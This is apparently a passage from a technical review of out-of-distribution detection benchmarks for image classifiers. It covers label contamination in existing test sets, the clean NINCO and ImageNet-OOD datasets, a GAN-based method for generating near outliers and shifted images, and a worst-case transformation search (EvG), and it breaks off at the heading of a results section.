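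Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, a whole outlier class overlaps with an ImageNet class, as ImageNet-O's "pickle" does with "cucumber". Choosing classes carefully can fix this. In incidental contamination, the outlier class doesn't overlap, but an individual image also shows an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plate under a table knife. Someone has to look at the image to find it. OpenImage-O's creators removed the four texture words that clearly overlap with ImageNet classes, but 20.0% of the remaining Textures images still showed an object from an ImageNet class.

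The easy half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark is more contaminated than the hard half, so a long WordNet path from the training classes is a poor guide to what an image shows. A classifier used for filtering may be confident about a supposed outlier because it has correctly recognised a training class, so keeping the images with the highest confidence probably keeps many contaminated ones. Hendrycks and colleagues reviewed the filtered images for ImageNet-O by hand, but a fifth of the dataset still shows ImageNet classes.

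Bitterwolf and colleagues scored a Vision Transformer on the 400-image samples before and after removing the contaminated images. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The detectors were therefore much better than their published scores suggested, and the contamination had hidden part of the advantage of Mahalanobis distance. More than 85% of the Species "outliers" that one strong detector was marked wrong for accepting did contain an ImageNet class.

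Contamination can also favour the weaker classifier. One photograph from Places shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. The Vision Transformer recognised the pole with high confidence, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 had low confidence in every class, so the test counted it as having detected an outlier.

### How contamination limits AUROC

Suppose that a share $c$ of the test outliers really shows training classes, and that a detector scores these images just like other in-distribution images. AUROC compares a random test outlier with a random in-distribution image. With probability $1-c$ the outlier is real, and a perfect detector always scores it higher. With probability $c$ both images are in-distribution, so the comparison is a coin toss. Therefore

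$$\text{AUROC} \le (1-c)\cdot 1 + c\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{c}{2}$$

With 20% contamination, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of 90%. The audit's figures give a maximum of 89.9% for ImageNet-O, 87.2% for Textures and about 70% for Places. Contamination also limits how low FPR95 can go, because a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images also accepts 95% of those contaminating the test set. FPR95 therefore cannot fall below $0.95c$, where $c$ is the contaminated fraction of the test set. This minimum is 19% for ImageNet-O and 57% for Places.

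For the same reason, contamination makes the differences between detectors look smaller. If a detector has an AUROC of $A$ on the real outliers, its measured AUROC at contamination rate $c$ is $(1-c)A + c/2$. A lead of five points on the real outliers shrinks to four at 20% contamination and to two at 60%.

Real detectors can exceed these limits because many of the training-class objects are small or partly hidden. But they can only do so by giving outlier-like scores to images that show training classes, which is a mistake. Take a test set with 20% contamination and two detectors:

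- Detector A has an AUROC of 95% on the real outliers and treats the contaminated images as in-distribution. It measures 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%.
- Detector B has an AUROC of only 90% on the real outliers but overlooks objects in the background, so contaminated images score higher than ordinary in-distribution images 80% of the time. It measures 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%.

The worse detector scores two points higher. A high score on a contaminated set is therefore weak evidence that a detector is good, and small differences between detectors on such a set mean very little.

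### NINCO and its unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and challenging test set requires checking the images by hand, because an automatic filter would already need to be a strong detector. Their own set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes are species of living things, and the rest include foods, household objects and scenes.

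They first checked each class against dictionary definitions and biological classifications, and excluded it if it fit any of the names ImageNet gives a class. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet class is called "orangutan", even though its Latin name covers only the Bornean species. They then inspected every image, with a Vision Transformer's five best guesses beside it to remind them of the 1,000 classes. They dropped any image where a training-class object was even partly visible, and any where they were unsure.

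Results vary widely by class. The best detector, a Vision Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and scored by Mahalanobis distance, had an average FPR95 of 27.5%, compared with 51.9% for softmax confidence on the same network. It accepted none of the California pitcher plants, but it accepted 84% of the donuts and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often classified as bagels and sea lions respectively. A similar network trained to recognise all the ImageNet-21K classes identified 92% of the seals as fur seals, so they are hard but not impossible to recognise.

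Many NINCO classes also appear in ImageNet-21K, so pre-trained models may already have been trained on them. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the overlapping classes with the rest and found that pre-training helped about equally on both. They chose the 64 classes by judgement, which remains a weakness.

They also provide 17 synthetic "unit tests" of 400 images each, including plain black, white and grey images, coloured stripes, several kinds of noise and photographs with shuffled pixels. The images come from simple recipes and look nothing like ImageNet photographs, so they test something different from the near outliers that Mukhoti and colleagues generate. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

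Many detectors that do well on photographs failed tests on simple images, such as solid colours and stripes. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image. Softmax confidence on the same network rejected all of them but accepted 60.5% of the images with horizontal stripes. Mahalanobis distance failed more than one test on at least 21 of 26 models, although it passed all of them on the best Vision Transformer. A broken or covered camera can easily produce a black image, so accepting such images is a practical problem that a test set of photographs would miss.

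### ImageNet-OOD

NINCO's images mostly come from outside the ImageNet collection. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, worried that detectors could exploit the resulting differences in appearance. They wanted a set with as much semantic shift and as little covariate shift as possible, so they returned to ImageNet-21K, whose images come from the same collection process as ImageNet's. To avoid contamination they removed:

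- the ImageNet classes and everything above or below them in WordNet, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream;
- every kind of organism, because WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories. "Herbivore", for example, includes pictures of cattle but has no link to the class "cattle";
- classes that belong to a broader category that the classifier may have learned instead. A classifier that separates dogs from vehicles may really separate animals from vehicles, and it is then unclear whether a cat is new.

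Yang and colleagues then spent 20 hours selecting classes by eye, which excluded pairs like "viola" and "violin", and another six hours removing mislabelled images. They kept 31,807 images in 637 classes. Because they removed all organisms, the set has no equivalent of NINCO's fur seals, so the two clean sets cover rather different outliers.

The table shows average AUROCs for five of the nine detection methods compared on 13 convolutional networks. In the last column, the in-distribution images are the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R.

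| Detector | OpenImage-O against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| ViM (combines logits and activations) | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B (simplifies the activations) | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |

On OpenImage-O, which draws on a different photo collection, ASH-B beats softmax confidence by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD it does slightly worse than softmax confidence, which none of the nine methods beats by as much as one point. This suggests that the newer methods improved mostly by detecting differences in appearance. The last column supports this, because all five detectors have an AUROC below 50% there, which means they usually give a more outlier-like score to a painting of a training class than to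 a photograph of a new class. The newer methods do this more often than softmax confidence.

After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, an ImageNet class, a ResNet-50 still classified it correctly with 98% confidence. But the share of ImageNet-OOD images that ViM ranked as less in-distribution than the photograph fell from 99% to 61.6%. They also ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights. These networks have no training distribution, so AUROC should be about 50% on any dataset. It was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors flagged blurred images as outliers and treated noisy ones as in-distribution.

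Softmax confidence was also best at catching the classifier's mistakes, a goal for which sensitivity to appearance might be useful, as Averly and Chao propose. Its AUROC on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD together was 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for the maximum logit. The maximum logit was 0.7 points better at detecting new classes, but this advantage came from giving better scores to ImageNet images that the classifier gets wrong. A detector meant to catch mistakes should give those images worse scores.

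These conclusions may not extend to other networks, since all 13 were convolutional and were trained only on ImageNet. NINCO gives similar results for a ResNet-50, where softmax confidence, energy and ViM all average between 81% and 82% AUROC. But newer methods do help on some networks, even on a clean test set. For the pre-trained Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis distance reaches 95.0%, compared with 87.2% for softmax confidence.

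### The case for hand-chosen sets

Despite these problems, hand-chosen sets have advantages over generated ones because they show objects that a deployed classifier could encounter. If a detector accepts 84% of donuts, a developer knows what the failure is and can judge whether it matters. A failure on scrambled patches of a dog is harder to interpret because a camera is unlikely to produce such an image.

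People can also check the labels. The audit was possible only because anyone can look at a picture labelled "striped" and see a zebra. Most photographs show something definite, though some are borderline, and reference works can settle many of the difficult cases. When an image shows no recognisable object, a reviewer can only judge whether any training class is still visible in it.

A fixed set also lets different groups compare their results directly, which is harder when each classifier gets its own images. Researchers can also repair a fixed set. Bitterwolf and colleagues released 2,715 clean images from eleven existing test sets so that older detectors can be rescored on them. But a fixed set does not get harder as detectors improve, so the popular benchmarks became saturated. Replacing one takes a lot of work. Graduate students spent several months building ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O,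 which together have fewer than 10,000 images.

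## Learning a generator from perceptual and semantic constraints

Mukhoti and colleagues train a network to generate test images, whereas building a hand-chosen set means searching for photographs that suit the classifier under test. Their method requires the classifier's training data and some pretrained networks, but no outside collection of outliers, so it could also produce tests for training sets that have no obvious out-of-distribution dataset to pair with them. Other researchers had already generated outliers, but mostly to train better detectors rather than to test them.

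The hard part is specifying what the network should produce. Near outliers should look like the training data but show none of its classes, while shifted images should look different but keep their classes. The method measures visual similarity and class content as two separate numbers that training can raise or lower. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2022 and a workshop paper in 2023, with the same method in both.

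### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks with opposite training goals. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. Training alternates between the two. Updates to the discriminator raise

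$$\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

which is highest when real images get a probability of 1 and generated ones get 0. Updates to the generator lower the term on the right. If the discriminator gives a generated image a probability of 0.1, that term is log 0.9, or −0.11. At a probability of 0.9 it is −2.30. The generated images therefore become harder to tell from the training images. (The paper's appendix prints a minus sign between the two terms, presumably by mistake, since the text describes the discriminator's loss as unchanged.)

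Pix2Pix is a GAN whose generator takes an image and random numbers and outputs a changed version of that image. People typically train it on pairs of images, such as a street map and an aerial photograph of the same place. Its discriminator takes the input and output together and classifies the pair as real or generated.

Mukhoti and colleagues want Pix2Pix to learn a change that nobody specified in advance, so they have no target images and use the input as its own target. Each real pair is therefore the same image twice. With nothing else in the loss, the best solution would be to copy the input exactly, so any change in appearance has to come from the loss terms they add.

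### LPIPS

Pixel-by-pixel comparison is a poor guide to how alike two images look. A photograph moved slightly to the left looks the same, but almost every pixel may have changed. LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares the activations that the two images produce in a pretrained convolutional network. Mukhoti and colleagues write it as

$$\text{LPIPS}(x_1,x_2) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\,\lVert f^l(x_1)-f^l(x_2)\rVert_2^2$$

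Here $f^l(x)$ denotes the activations in layer $l$, a grid of $H_l \times W_l$ positions with several numbers at each. Dividing by the number of positions averages over the grid. The sum covers several layers, so it includes fine details such as edges as well as larger patterns. The pretrained network is a VGG, an older convolutional design. Mukhoti and colleagues chose LPIPS over other measures of image similarity because it is known to correlate well with human judgement.

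The paper describes LPIPS as a cosine distance, but its formula uses a squared Euclidean distance. The two differ only by a constant factor if the activations $a$ and $b$ at each position are first scaled to length one, because then $\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$.

LPIPS compares two images at a time, so the distance from a generated image to a whole training set is undefined until one chooses which training images to compare it with. It also compares activations at the same positions, so two pictures of the same dog can be far apart if the dog is on the left in one and on the right in the other.

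### Ensemble mutual information

For the semantic axis, the method needs a number that shows whether an image belongs to a training class. The confidence of one classifier won't do, since classifiers are often confident about outliers. Mukhoti and colleagues use the disagreement between several classifiers, measured by mutual information (MI). For an ensemble of $T$ networks, where network $t$ gives the class probabilities $p_t$, it is

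$$\text{MI}(x) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

with $H$ the entropy from the softmax entropy score. The formula takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions.

Suppose two classifiers choose between two classes. One predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 with natural logarithms. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.325, so MI = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both classifiers predict (0.5, 0.5), the average has the same entropy as each prediction, 0.693, so MI is 0. MI is also 0 if both predict (0.9, 0.1). MI is therefore high only when the classifiers disagree, and it doesn't measure uncertainty they share.

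The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the right network parameters as unknown. MI measures how much one would expect to learn about the parameters from the image's label. Exact Bayesian calculations require too much computation for deep networks, so a handful of separately trained networks stands in for the full range of plausible parameters. The label shows which of these networks to trust more only if their predictions differ.

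Mukhoti and colleagues assume that images of training classes have low MI and images of other classes have high MI. To get more disagreement, they build the ensemble from different network designs, using four for MNIST, six for the two CIFAR datasets and three for ImageNet (ResNet-18, MobileNet-v3-Large and EfficientNet-B0).

### The loss for near outliers

The generator for near outliers turns random numbers into images. Training minimises

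$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{near}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))] + \lambda_p\,\mathbb{E}_{x,z}[\text{LPIPS}(x,G(z))] - \lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\text{MI}(G(z))]$$

where the weights $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_s$ set how much the perceptual and semantic terms count.

- The *GAN term* falls when the discriminator rates the generated images as more likely to be real.
- The *perceptual term* has a plus sign, so training lowers the LPIPS distance between generated images and training images $x$.
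- The *semantic term* has a minus sign, so training raises the ensemble's disagreement about the generated images.

These goals conflict. The discriminator's real training images all show training classes, so the generator can easily lower the GAN term by producing an ordinary picture of one of those classes. But the classifiers would agree about such a picture, which leaves MI near zero. The result is a compromise that depends on how the terms are weighted.

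### The loss for shifted images

The generator for shifted images is the Pix2Pix network, which takes a training image $x$ and changes it. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}[\log(1-D(x,G(x,z)))] - \lambda_p\,\mathbb{E}_{x,z}[\text{LPIPS}(x,G(x,z))] + \lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}_{x,z}[\text{MI}(G(x,z))]$$

With the signs of the two added terms reversed, training raises the LPIPS distance between the image and its changed version and lowers the ensemble's disagreement about the changed version. The GAN term works against the LPIPS term because real pairs contain two identical images. This limits how far the output can move from the input.

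| | Near outliers | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the generator | Random numbers | A training image and random numbers |
| Effect of training on LPIPS | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Effect of training on MI | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Intended closeness to the training data | In looks | In content |
| Type of network | DCGAN (MNIST), BigGAN (CIFAR, ImageNet) | Pix2Pix |
| Weights | $\lambda_p = 1$, $\lambda_s$ from 0.5 to 3 | $\lambda_p = 2$, $\lambda_s = 1$ |

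Only the shifted generator transforms an existing image, so a near outlier is not an altered version of any particular photograph.

### Choosing weights and filtering by disagreement

DCGAN is a simple convolutional GAN, and BigGAN is a larger one that produces more realistic images. For near outliers, Mukhoti and colleagues keep $\lambda_p$ at 1 and vary $\lambda_s$ from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.25, which gives eleven GANs for each dataset. They pool the images from all eleven, so the benchmark mixes images made with low and high weights on disagreement. For shifted images, they search over both weights and keep the pair that gives "the best results" on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, without defining "best".

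They then compute MI for every generated near outlier, using the same ensemble as in training. They keep only images with an MI between 0.2 and 0.6 for CIFAR-10, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

The *lower bound* removes images that probably show a training class. Mukhoti and colleagues set it by comparing the MI values of real validation images and generated images, then taking the lowest value that minimised the overlap. The bound is higher for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, presumably because classifiers disagree more about ordinary images when there are more classes.

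The *upper bound* removes generated images with very high MI, which no longer look like the training data. It is always 0.4 above the lower bound. The paper gives no derivation for this width and reports only that the settings worked well in practice.

In the simple case where every network puts all its probability on one class, MI depends only on how the networks split across classes. The table shows which splits fall inside each dataset's MI range.

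| Training set | Networks | MI range | Vote splits inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 0.1–0.5 | None (3 against 1 gives 0.56) |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 0.2–0.6 | 5 against 1 (0.45) |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.4–0.8 | 5 against 1 (0.45), 4 against 2 (0.64), 3 against 3 (0.69) |
| ImageNet | 3 | 0.4–0.8 | 2 against 1 (0.64) |

Real networks spread their probability over several classes, which lets many other patterns pass too. But the table shows that the filter selects images on which the networks partly disagree. If the three ImageNet networks are each certain of a different class, MI is 1.10 and the filter rejects the image. On CIFAR-10, an image can pass even when five of the six networks are certain of the same class.

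MI values also aren't directly comparable between ensembles of different sizes, because MI can't exceed the logarithm of the number of networks. This maximum is 1.10 for the three ImageNet networks and 1.79 for the six CIFAR-100 networks, so the lower bound of 0.4 is 36% of the maximum on ImageNet but only 22% on CIFAR-100.

### What the perceptual term rewards

The following analysis of the two constraints is based on the formulas, not on experiments in the paper. The near-outlier loss averages LPIPS over training images $x$ and random inputs $z$, but neither version of the paper states how to pair training images with generated images. The usual way to estimate such an average is to pair them at random.

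With random pairing, the average has a simple form. Write $\phi(x)$ for all the activations of an image in one long list, scaled so that LPIPS is the squared distance between two lists. Let $\mu$ be the average of $\phi(x)$ over the training images. For a generated image $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(g)\rVert^2 = \lVert\phi(g)-\mu\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_x\lVert\phi(x)-\mu\rVert^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the generated image, so training can't change it. The perceptual term can therefore only pull $\phi(g)$ towards the average $\mu$, and it doesn't measure closeness to any actual image.

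For example, suppose the activations are a single number, −1 for half of the training images and +1 for the other half. A generated image with the value 0 has a squared distance of 1 from every training image, so its average is 1. An exact copy of a training image with the value +1 has a squared distance of 0 from half of them and 4 from the rest, so its average is 2. The image with the value 0 scores better even though it resembles none of the training images. In general, an image with exactly the average activations would have half the expected squared distance of a randomly chosen training image.

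Pairing within classes would help somewhat. BigGAN can take a class label as input, and Mukhoti and colleagues probably used one, because they refer to the "original" class of each near outlier. If they also drew the training image from that class, $\mu$ would be the average of one class and keep more of what the class looks like. But a class contains dogs facing left and dogs facing right, and their average is still not close to either.

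Comparing each generated image with its nearest training image would better match the definition of a near outlier. Long and colleagues measure distance in roughly this way for IS-OOD, but with CLIP features. This comparison would be much slower during training because the nearest image changes as the generator improves.

Any realism in the near outliers probably comes mainly from the GAN term. The discriminator would easily detect a blurry average, which limits how much the perceptual term can blur the images. The shifted generator doesn't have this problem because its loss compares each image with its own changed version.

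### What the disagreement filter removes

MI is zero whenever all the classifiers make the same prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. Suppose two dog-breed classifiers both give a wolf a probability of 0.9 of being a husky. Their MI is 0, just as it would be for a real husky, so the filter would discard the wolf.

The filter therefore removes the outliers that every classifier confidently assigns to the same wrong class, which are arguably the most dangerous ones. Collections of real images contain such outliers, including viceroy butterflies that classifiers mistake for monarchs, but the benchmark would probably exclude a similar generated image.

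There is still a good reason for the filter. Without labels, an ensemble's outputs can't distinguish a wolf that every member classifies as a husky from a picture of an actual husky. Keeping such images would let in contamination, as happened with ImageNet-O, which consists of a classifier's confident mistakes. The MI filter instead gives up some of the hardest outliers to exclude clear pictures of training classes.

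Selecting for high MI doesn't exclude every image of the training classes, because the classifiers can also disagree about unusual ones. Mukhoti and colleagues note that researchers also use MI in active learning to choose the unlabelled images that would improve a model most. These are often odd examples of known classes, such as a dog photographed from above. High MI suggests that the classifiers lack experience with an image, which can happen even when its class is not new.

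Using MI to train the generator, as well as to filter its images, adds another risk. The generator's updates depend on how the ensemble's outputs respond to each pixel, so training could produce faint patterns that make these particular networks' predictions diverge without changing what a person would see. A picture of a ship could then enter the benchmark as an outlier.

The filter also affects the scores of some detectors directly. Rearranging the formula for MI gives

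$$\text{predictive entropy} = \text{MI} + \text{average entropy of the networks}$$

Entropy is never negative, so every CIFAR-10 image that passes the filter has a predictive entropy of at least 0.2 for the filtering ensemble. Predictive entropy is also one of the detector scores in the test. The images that are hardest for an entropy detector have an entropy close to zero, so the filter excludes them. This is guaranteed only for the filtering ensemble, but for the CIFAR datasets that ensemble includes all six convolutional designs under test, so the tested models may well respond to the images in a similar way. This should make the benchmark easier for them, although they still scored lower on it than on the usual CIFAR pairs.

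### What the near outliers look like

Mukhoti and colleagues saw that near outliers for ten ImageNet classes had the oddly ordered patches described earlier, and they report the same pattern for other classes.

The loss may explain this, though they don't test it. Patches of fur or feathers in the right style help satisfy the discriminator, and arranging them in an unfamiliar way can make the classifiers disagree. LPIPS compares activations position by position, so moving the patches would raise the distance to a specific photograph. But random pairing gives the generator no specific photograph to stay close to, so the perceptual term would do little to keep a dog's head attached to its body.

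These generated images resemble the training classes more in texture and colour than in overall shape. A wolf or a viceroy butterfly is a different kind of near outlier, a coherent object that closely resembles a training class. The loss allows coherent objects, but the generator was trained only on pictures of the training classes, so it had no examples of wolves to learn from.

### Sanity checks on CIFAR-10

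To check that the images have the intended properties, Mukhoti and colleagues tested the two CIFAR-10 benchmarks on each axis.

For the semantic axis, they classified the images with an ensemble of six networks and compared the predictions with the original classes in a confusion matrix, a table showing how often each class gets each prediction. The predictions broadly matched the original labels on shifted images but were mostly wrong on near outliers. The ensemble used the same six network designs as the one from training, but it was a different ensemble.

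The result for near outliers is weaker evidence than it seems. A misclassified image may show an object from another training class or an unusual example of the right one. The filter also makes some errors inevitable, because it keeps only images on which networks disagree, and when networks choose different classes, at most one can be correct. One would expect a high error rate if the images showed no training class, but the filter would produce errors even if some of them did.

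For the perceptual axis, they used the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images instead of two single images. It passes both sets through a pretrained network and compares the means $m_1, m_2$ and covariances $C_1, C_2$ of the activations:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A low value means the two sets look alike overall. The near outliers had a much lower distance from the CIFAR-10 training set than SVHN did, and a slightly lower one than CIFAR-100. The shifted images had a very high distance. Mukhoti and colleagues compared them with CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Most, but not all, of the corruptions had a lower distance than the shifted images, even at the strongest setting.

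In the 2023 version, Mukhoti and colleagues stress that FID was not part of the training loss, which makes it a fairly independent check. The low FID also eases the worry about the perceptual term. FID includes the covariance, so it should be high for a generator that produces only average-looking images. The low value suggests that the GAN term prevented this.

But the margin over CIFAR-100 is small, so by this measure a hand-chosen set already in common use looks almost as similar to CIFAR-10 as images generated for the purpose. FID also doesn't measure whether an image contains a training class. Ordinary pictures of dogs and ships from the same source as the training data would have a very low distance too.

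In a separate test on ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues compared the learned shift with standard corruptions such as blur and added noise. They scaled every type of change to alter the pixels by the same total amount, then measured LPIPS between each image and its changed version. The learned shift had the highest LPIPS. This shows that the training worked, since the shift changed the network's activations more than other changes of the same size did. But it is not independent evidence of a larger visible change, because the generator was trained to maximise the same measure with the same type of network.

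### Whether shifted images keep their labels

By definition, a shifted image must still show the class of the original. The loss doesn't enforce this, because it never uses the label. The semantic term only requires the classifiers to agree. If they all classify a changed picture of a dog as a cat, MI is zero, just as it would be if they all predicted dog. Penalising a low probability for the original class would preserve the label more directly.

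The calibration results on shifted CIFAR-10 suggest that many predictions no longer match. Across six networks, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 49.6% and 56.3%. If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy. Average confidence can't exceed 100%, so

$$\text{accuracy} \le 100\% - \text{ECE}$$

The networks therefore classified at most 44% to 50% of the shifted images correctly, compared with 94% to 96% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. If their average confidence on the shifted images was 90%, their accuracy was 34% to 40%.

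The calculation assumes that the networks are overconfident. Mukhoti and colleagues show overconfidence directly only for Vision Transformers on shifted ImageNet. It is very likely on CIFAR-10 too, because underconfidence could produce an equally large error only if the networks were almost always right while giving their answers a probability of about 50% or less.

An accuracy of around 50% is compatible with the claim that the predictions broadly match the labels. If a network classifies 46% of the images correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the nine other classes, each wrong class gets 6% of the predictions. The correct class then stands out in a confusion matrix even though most of the predictions are wrong.

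In the 2023 version, Mukhoti and colleagues expect the learned change to produce "inaccurate but confident" predictions and use this to explain the high calibration error. But in their sanity check, they take correct predictions as evidence that the changed images still match their labels. That evidence weakens as the predictions become less accurate, so the explanation fits poorly with the check.

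A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies most ImageNet-Sketch drawings, although people can recognise many of them easily. Low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that images no longer match their labels. If a classifier does poorly on shifted images labelled "dog", the images may show clear dogs that it fails to recognise, or they may no longer show dogs at all. We can't tell which from its predictions.

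The difference affects how to interpret the calibration error. Suppose 30% of the shifted images no longer show any class, and a network is 90% confident on every image. If it classifies 70% of the remaining images correctly, its overall accuracy is 49% and its measured ECE is 41%. On the images that still have a valid label, the gap between confidence and accuracy is only 20 points. About two-thirds of the measured error would therefore come from images with no correct answer.

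Only people can judge whether the images still show their classes, and neither version of the paper reports a human check of the shifted images or the near outliers beyond the researchers' own look at examples. Researchers could easily run such a check for CIFAR-10 by showing people 400 images from each benchmark and asking which of the ten classes, if any, each image shows. As in the NINCO audit, a sample of that size would be large enough to estimate the share of wrongly labelled images to within about five percentage points.

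## Searching plausible transformations for the worst case

Labels are easier to keep right when the search starts from images that are already outliers. Tilting or recolouring a house number won't turn it into an animal or a vehicle. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) use this in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*. Their protocol, Evaluation-via-Generation (EvG), starts with a hand-chosen outlier dataset and searches plausible variations of its images for the ones a given detector most readily accepts.

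No collection of cat photographs has every combination of eye colour and fur colour, so a detector may reject all the photographs and still accept some cats. Earlier tests looked for such failures by adding faint noise to an outlier $x_{\text{out}}$. They allowed any image $x$ with $\|x-x_{\text{out}}\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no pixel value could change by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues criticised evaluations of supposedly robust detectors for using changes that were too small or attacks that were too weak. Yoon and colleagues object that this kind of noise rarely occurs naturally, and that a detector can withstand it but still fail on other outliers.

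### Variation models

EvG limits the search to a variation model, the set of images that a generator $g$ can produce from a short list of numbers $z$ within a bounded set $\mathcal{Z}$:

$$\mathcal{T}_g = \{\,g(z) : z \in \mathcal{Z}\,\}$$

Yoon and colleagues use three of them:

- The *affine* model changes a real outlier by five numbers. It can rotate the image by up to 45° either way, shift it by up to 10 pixels along each axis, scale it by 0.9 to 1.5 and shear it by up to 30°.
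- The *colour* model uses four numbers. Brightness and contrast range from half to one and a half times the original, saturation ranges from zero to double, and the hue can take any value.
- The *StyleGAN2* model is a GAN trained on the outlier dataset. It turns a code of 64 numbers into a new image, such as a house number that nobody photographed.

Yoon and colleagues set the affine ranges by hand, and some are wide. The largest shift is almost a third of the width of the images, which are 32 pixels wide. But the transformations have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixel noise, which can change each of an image's 3,072 values separately.

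None of the variation models refers to the training data, and EvG has no counterpart to the LPIPS term of Mukhoti and colleagues. EvG measures closeness only by the detector's score, so an image can rank highest because a pink tint happens to fool the detector. EvG therefore finds hard outliers, but they are "near" only if "near" is defined as hard.

### The search

Let $f(x)$ be the detector score. The worst case is the code $z$ with the lowest (least outlier-like) score $f(g(z))$. An ordinary local search easily gets stuck at a code that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Yoon and colleagues saw this happen with coordinate descent, which adjusts one number at a time. They instead draw codes from an "adversarial distribution":

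$$p(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(-\frac{f(g(z))}{T}\right)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the distribution favours low scores. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the worst case. Yoon and colleagues use $T=1$ and rescale each detector's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on in-distribution images. A code is then about 2.7 times as probable as one whose score is one standard deviation higher.

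Computing $Z$ would require scoring every possible code. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm avoids this because it only compares two codes at a time:

1. Pick a random code, generate its image and score it.
2. Propose a nearby code by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.
3. Move there if the new score is lower. If it is higher by $\Delta$, move with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, which is 37% for a rise of one standard deviation and 5% for a rise of three.
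4. Repeat for 2,000 steps and keep the image with the lowest score along the way.

The occasional moves to a higher score let the search escape from local minima. (The appendix prints the difference in step 3 with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since that would favour high scores. It also describes keeping the last image instead of the lowest-scoring one, which would be a milder test.)

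Each run of these steps is called a chain. Yoon and colleagues run 5,000 chains to produce 5,000 test outliers. In the affine and colour models, each chain varies one particular test image. In the StyleGAN2 model, all the chains search the same space from different starting points.

The method needs only the detector's scores, not its gradients, but it requires about 10 million scores for each detector and variation model. Yoon and colleagues' timings on a single graphics processor suggest that scoring alone would take about half an hour for a fast detector and about three days for CSI, the slowest.

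### Average and worst-case testing

An ordinary test set contains one version of each outlier, so it measures how a detector does on average. EvG measures how it does on the worst version that a search can find. If a share $q$ of the variants fools the detector, the probability that $n$ independent draws include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If one variant in 1,000 causes a failure, the probability of finding at least one such variant in 2,000 draws is 0.86. The search is therefore likely to find a failure that is very rare in an average test.

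The table shows how much this can affect AUROC for two imaginary detectors if the variants that fool a detector score lower than every in-distribution image and all other variants score higher.

| Share of variants that fool the detector | AUROC on random variants | Probability of finding one in 2,000 draws | AUROC on the worst variant found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 86% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 18% | 82% |

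These detectors have nearly the same average score but very different worst-case scores. The worst-case score depends on the number of draws, however, and with 20,000 draws the second detector would also get an AUROC of 14%. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if every detector gets the same search.

The formula is only a rough guide to EvG because the steps of a chain are not independent. Each step stays close to the last one, so a chain explores a smaller range of transformations than 2,000 separate draws would. But it also moves towards low scores, which helps if scores fall gradually on the way to a failure.

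The more relevant test depends on how the detector will be used. Images from a roadside camera vary more or less at random, so average performance matters more. If someone can keep submitting altered images until one is accepted, worst-case performance matters more.

### Results on CIFAR-10 against SVHN

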